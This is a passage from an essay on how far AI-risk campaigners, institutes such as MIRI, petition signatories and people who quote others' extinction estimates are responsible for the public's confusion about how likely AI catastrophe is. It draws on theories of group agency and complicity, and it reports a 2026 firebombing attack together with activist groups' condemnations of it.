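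The fourth premise, that campaigners don't correct the confusion, is false as stated. MIRI has written that almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the subject disagrees with its estimate. Christiano published a list of probabilities because people had misunderstood him. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), made a video about the book that tries to include the most important critiques. Its presenter, Aric, described finding the book compelling and ending up more worried than before. Viewers hear the near-certain message and also learn that informed people reject it.

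Most corrections appear on forums and in long posts, while the mixed message reaches people through headlines, slogans and book covers. So the argument succeeds against some people some of the time. It is strongest against professional communicators who know that their audience has misunderstood something and find the misunderstanding useful, and it hardly applies to the retired engineer.

### When an institute speaks

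The fifth premise is about people, but some of the speakers are organisations. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. A company deciding whether to recall a faulty heater meets all three. MIRI evidently does too, since it can decide what to publish about extinction and argue internally about whether it is true.

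If an institute put the risk at 95 percent in a book and at 10 percent in a leaflet, without explaining that the figures covered different things, it would have contradicted itself, even if different employees wrote the book and the leaflet. The fifth step is therefore false for such organisations, as it is for the firm whose two salesmen promise a customer incompatible things.

It is harder to say which statements belong to the institute. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two ways for a group to assert something. Its members can coordinate, as when ten protesters each hold up one letter of a word, or a spokesperson with the proper authority can speak for it. Lackey considers the second way central, and holds that the group itself makes the assertion, even if no member would make it personally.

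An exchange in 2026 shows how easily outsiders can mistake what an organisation's staff say for its official position. Alexander had accused MIRI of having a strategy of undermining effective altruists, but retracted this when Shlegeris objected. He had seen several people who worked on MIRI's communications criticising effective altruists, and had assumed that anything enough of them said in a serious tone was on some level MIRI's position. Yudkowsky had since explained that it wasn't. Bensinger's forum profile has a similar disclaimer, though it acknowledges that he and his employer "agree about an awful lot".

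The disclaimer works on Lackey's account because it withdraws the authority that Bensinger's job would otherwise suggest. But Alexander has followed MIRI for well over a decade and still made the mistake, so the disclaimer can't do much to prevent it among people who come across a single post on social media. An institute whose communications staff argue in public under their own names should expect people to take their views as the institute's.

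Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the podcaster John Sherman had been the Center for AI Safety's director of public engagement for little more than two weeks when clips surfaced of him saying that a "proper reaction" to the AI race would be to burn the laboratories down. The centre parted ways with him and announced that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down. Whether or not parting with him was fair, the centre had a power to dismiss people that a movement lacks.

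### Signatories and borrowed numbers

Signatories have done something together, even though they have no shared office or staff. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) is about responsibility in such cases. His best-known example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no one crew made a noticeable difference. Kutz argues that the crew members are still accountable for what they did together because each of them intended to do his part.

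By this standard, each person who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 is responsible for it, even if it would have been just as famous without them. But they are responsible only for what the signatories meant to do together. Anyone who cites the signatures as evidence that extinction is likely is adding a claim of their own.

The limits are less clear for the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Stuart Russell and Zvi Mowshowitz both signed with different ideas of what it would forbid. They share a purpose only where their interpretations overlap. A signatory who knows that most readers will interpret the text more strictly than he does has a reason to say publicly how he interprets it, which the 2023 signatories did not have.

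Someone who quotes another person's estimate takes on a different responsibility. A campaigner who quotes Christiano's "50-50 chance of doom" claims both that Christiano said it and that it supports whatever the campaigner is asking for. Only the campaigner is responsible for the second claim. Christiano is responsible for the figure, but on Kutz's account he isn't complicit in a campaign he never meant to join, even if it displays his face on the side of its truck.

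The borrower is also responsible for leaving out his own estimate if he has one that is very different. Explaining why he should have mentioned it requires no claim about groups.

### A crowd with no one in charge

A loose movement fails List and Pettit's third condition, because nobody in it can choose what the movement says. But the philosopher Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that a group can sometimes be responsible without being organised. She imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another, although they could easily stop him if they acted together. They have no organisation, but any reasonable person can see what they ought to do, and Held thought that one could hold them responsible as a collection for not doing it.

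In another of her cases, passers-by find a man trapped after a building collapses, disagree about how to help him, and do nothing effective while he dies. Held did not blame them for failing to take the right action, because it isn't obvious, but she thought they might be responsible for failing to organise themselves well enough to decide what to do.

Both cases partly apply to AI campaigners. When campaigners argue from a probability, stating their own estimate is an obvious step and takes no organising. A joint public explanation of who believes what is more like the case of the collapsed building, because somebody would have to draft it and decide whom to include, and the drafters would probably quarrel about what counts as catastrophe. Held's reasoning suggests that campaigners who can see the need for such an explanation should at least try to produce one. The organisers of the February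 2026 summit did something similar when they published attendees' estimates.

Held's strangers, however, are few and can all see the victim. Tens of thousands of people have warned about AI, if we count everyone who has signed something, and most of them never see the confused reader. Even insiders can't agree on where the groups begin and end. When Shlegeris persuaded Alexander that his complaint about "MIRI & Co" was too broad, Alexander tried to narrow it to PauseAI, Bensinger, perhaps Yudkowsky and "a slightly different co", and admitted that he had no word for the people he meant. Bensinger apologised for blurring together Amodei and a group around Open Philanthropy, and was unsure how to divide the blame for the field's cautious habits between them, Oxford and MIRI itself.

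If people who have worked on this for years can't say who belongs to the group they are criticising, it is hard to see how that group as a whole could have a duty. The fifth step is therefore roughly right about the movement at large. But outsiders may still have reason to ask what the movement thinks. Pettit points out that parents often treat teenagers as responsible before they quite are, because this helps them become so, and that the same can work for groups. The question "what do you people believe?" has no answer, but a journalist who keeps asking it may prompt someone to carry out a survey.

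### How members separated themselves in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave moderates an unusually clear chance to say where they stood. In the week it got the most attention, Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and helps oversee Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, posted a thread about it. He was grateful to the authors for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but thought they were wrong that doom was inevitable. He cited 2022 estimates of about 0.4 to 3 percent from superforecasters and AI researchers, and added that most people wouldn't accept a 3 percent, or even a 0.3 percent, chance of the people they love dying.

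Anyone who saw the book and the thread that week encountered both framings, but could also see that they came from different people who openly disagreed. The heterogeneity reply is most convincing here, but the thread also created some confusion. One commenter objected that the book explicitly says about four times that doom is *not* inevitable. Another answered that it does treat doom as practically inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that moderates such as Robinson reject this conditional claim too. A third suspected Robinson of a motte-and-bailey, in which people who hadn't read the book would think it preached hopelessness, and he could retreat to the conditional version if anyone complained. The same commenter allowed that he might simply have been careless, which seems at least as likely.

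Robinson had also called his review "An Effective Altruism Take" on LinkedIn. He heads an organisation with the movement's name in its title, so a commenter worried that readers would think he spoke for all effective altruists, and suggested "Book Review" instead. In Lackey's terms, he risked seeming to have an authority that nobody had given him. He also quoted other people's probabilities and rejected one of them without giving his own, so readers had to guess his estimate.

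The discussion of Raemon's post contains better examples. Raemon defended the title as reasonable, but thought there was only about a 60 percent chance that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, and about an 80 percent chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. The researcher Neel Nanda disagreed with the title and thought the authors were unreasonably overconfident. He believed they were defending a probability above 98 percent, when "above 20 percent" would be far easier to defend and enough for many of their conclusions. But he did not accuse them of misconduct, and thought the book was probably still useful. A reader can tell from these comments what each of them believes, how far apart they are, and why they might still support some of the same measures.

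Dario Amodei drew the line less precisely in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought misalignment was a real risk with a measurable probability, but not inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

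Readers can tell from this that Amodei doesn't belong to the near-certain group, but not who does, because he didn't say whose thinking he considered quasi-religious. Bensinger thought the passage caricatured Yudkowsky and Soares, and objected that leaving out their names kept readers from checking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained of an "asymmetric bothsidesism" that posed as a sensible middle ground while dismissing anyone who spoke too plainly. Alexander was more sympathetic. He thought Amodei was trying to convey that the risks were serious while signalling that he wasn't one of "those MIRI people", so that he could reach readers MIRI had driven away.

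Alexander's explanation is plausible, and it gives Amodei a good reason to distance himself, but not to do so vaguely. If a critic who accuses campaigners of switching should name and quote someone, so should a moderate who accuses them of religious thinking.

### Disavowing violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted on the public server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack without qualification. It reported that the suspect had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no role in the group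 and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack and observed that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public server.

Others responded just as quickly. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. Stop AI, a separate group that protests outside AI companies, said that the suspect had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. According to the group, someone had told him firmly that it would, and he had stopped posting there.

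These statements show that organisations without a common leadership can send a consistent message within days when they want to. Each group spoke for itself, but their messages matched because they all agreed that firebombing a house is wrong. Consistency is harder for probabilities because the groups' estimates differ. If each had spoken for itself about the chance of extinction, the public would have heard mixed messages again.

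Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, spoke to people who disagreed about how far responsibility for the attack extended. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, accepted that the activist Holly Elmore had never advocated violence, but thought apocalyptic rhetoric could still radicalise anxious young people. She asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned that it was easy to conflate very different groups, and thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

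Weiss-Blatt's charge is separate from the complaint about mixed messages. She objects to the message that disaster is nearly certain, and would presumably object just as much if every campaigner repeated it. A moderate who has clearly stated a 10 percent estimate can fairly say that Weiss-Blatt is describing other people. Yudkowsky can't, so he has to answer that the warning is true, that he opposes violence, and that people may tell the truth about a danger even though a listener might react badly.

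Elmore's record complicates the claim that nobody controls a movement. She runs PauseAI US, which vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. She also told Goldman that she had expelled two men from PauseAI because they favoured breaking the law in protest. So individual groups can decide who speaks for them and on what terms. But the two men then founded Stop AI, whose name is confusingly similar, and after the attack reporters had to explain the difference between the groups.

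### Frame disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

Other movements have had this trouble. In a 1993 article, the sociologist Robert Benford described quarrels among groups that campaigned against nuclear weapons in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. He called them frame disputes, because sociologists use "frame" for the way a movement presents a problem, its causes and its remedy. He found three kinds: diagnostic disputes about what the problem was and who or what had caused it, prognostic disputes about what to do, and resonance disputes about how to present the matter so that it would move people.

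AI campaigners disagree about how likely catastrophe is, whether to ask for scaling policies or a ban, and whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a wise title. Raemon's post is partly about the title, since he considers whether a milder one, something like "everyone loses", would have let more of the field support the book.

Benford concluded that frame disputes could damage a movement but could also help it. The comparison with AI campaigners is limited, however. One disarmament group might blame the arms race on weapons manufacturers and another on distrust between governments, but listeners could see that both feared the same bombs. When AI campaigners disagree about probabilities, they disagree about how much there is to fear, and a listener may conclude that the whole subject is guesswork.

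The disputes about resonance bear on responsibility because people who argue about how a title will strike the public have thought about how the public will understand it. They can't later claim that they never foresaw the confusion, so the second premise of the argument for responsibility is hard for them to deny.

Benford (1997) later criticized his own field in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, faulting it for "monolithic tendencies" and for reification, the habit of treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. If sociologists who studied movements found it hard to avoid writing as though a movement's members all thought alike, newspaper readers can hardly be blamed for assuming it.

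### What each speaker owes

The different accounts of responsibility support different duties, and most of these are modest.

| Speaker | Account that applies | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who argues from a probability | Ordinary honesty, and Held for a crowd | Give your own estimate, with its outcome, period and condition |
| An institute | List and Pettit, Lackey | Keep official statements consistent, and make clear who speaks for it |
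| A signatory | Kutz | Answer for the text, and explain your reading if most people will take it differently |
| Someone who borrows a number | Kutz, and ordinary honesty | Name its source and condition, and say whether you share it |

Someone with no stable estimate can satisfy the first duty by saying so or by giving a range. "Somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, and I change my mind a lot" is more informative than "even a small chance would be too much". Someone who prefers to keep their estimate private can say that the argument doesn't depend on it and that listeners shouldn't infer one.

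Public correction is more demanding, and unreasonable to expect of everybody who notices a mistake. The case for it is strong when somebody uses your name or work to support a claim you reject and you can reach the people who heard it. An institute has a similar duty when one of its staff misrepresents its position. Outside these cases, MIRI and moderates who have clearly stated their own views have no duty to denounce each other.

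Anyone who makes a correction should first check what the other person said. Yudkowsky checked in 2013 and found that the talk did not contain the argument he had promised to renounce. Robinson's critics thought he had not checked what the book said. It also matters where the correction appears. MacAskill's review had more than a hundred thousand views on Twitter by the time Bensinger asked him to clarify it. Bensinger wanted him to do so loudly, since a forum comment would have reached only a small fraction of those readers.
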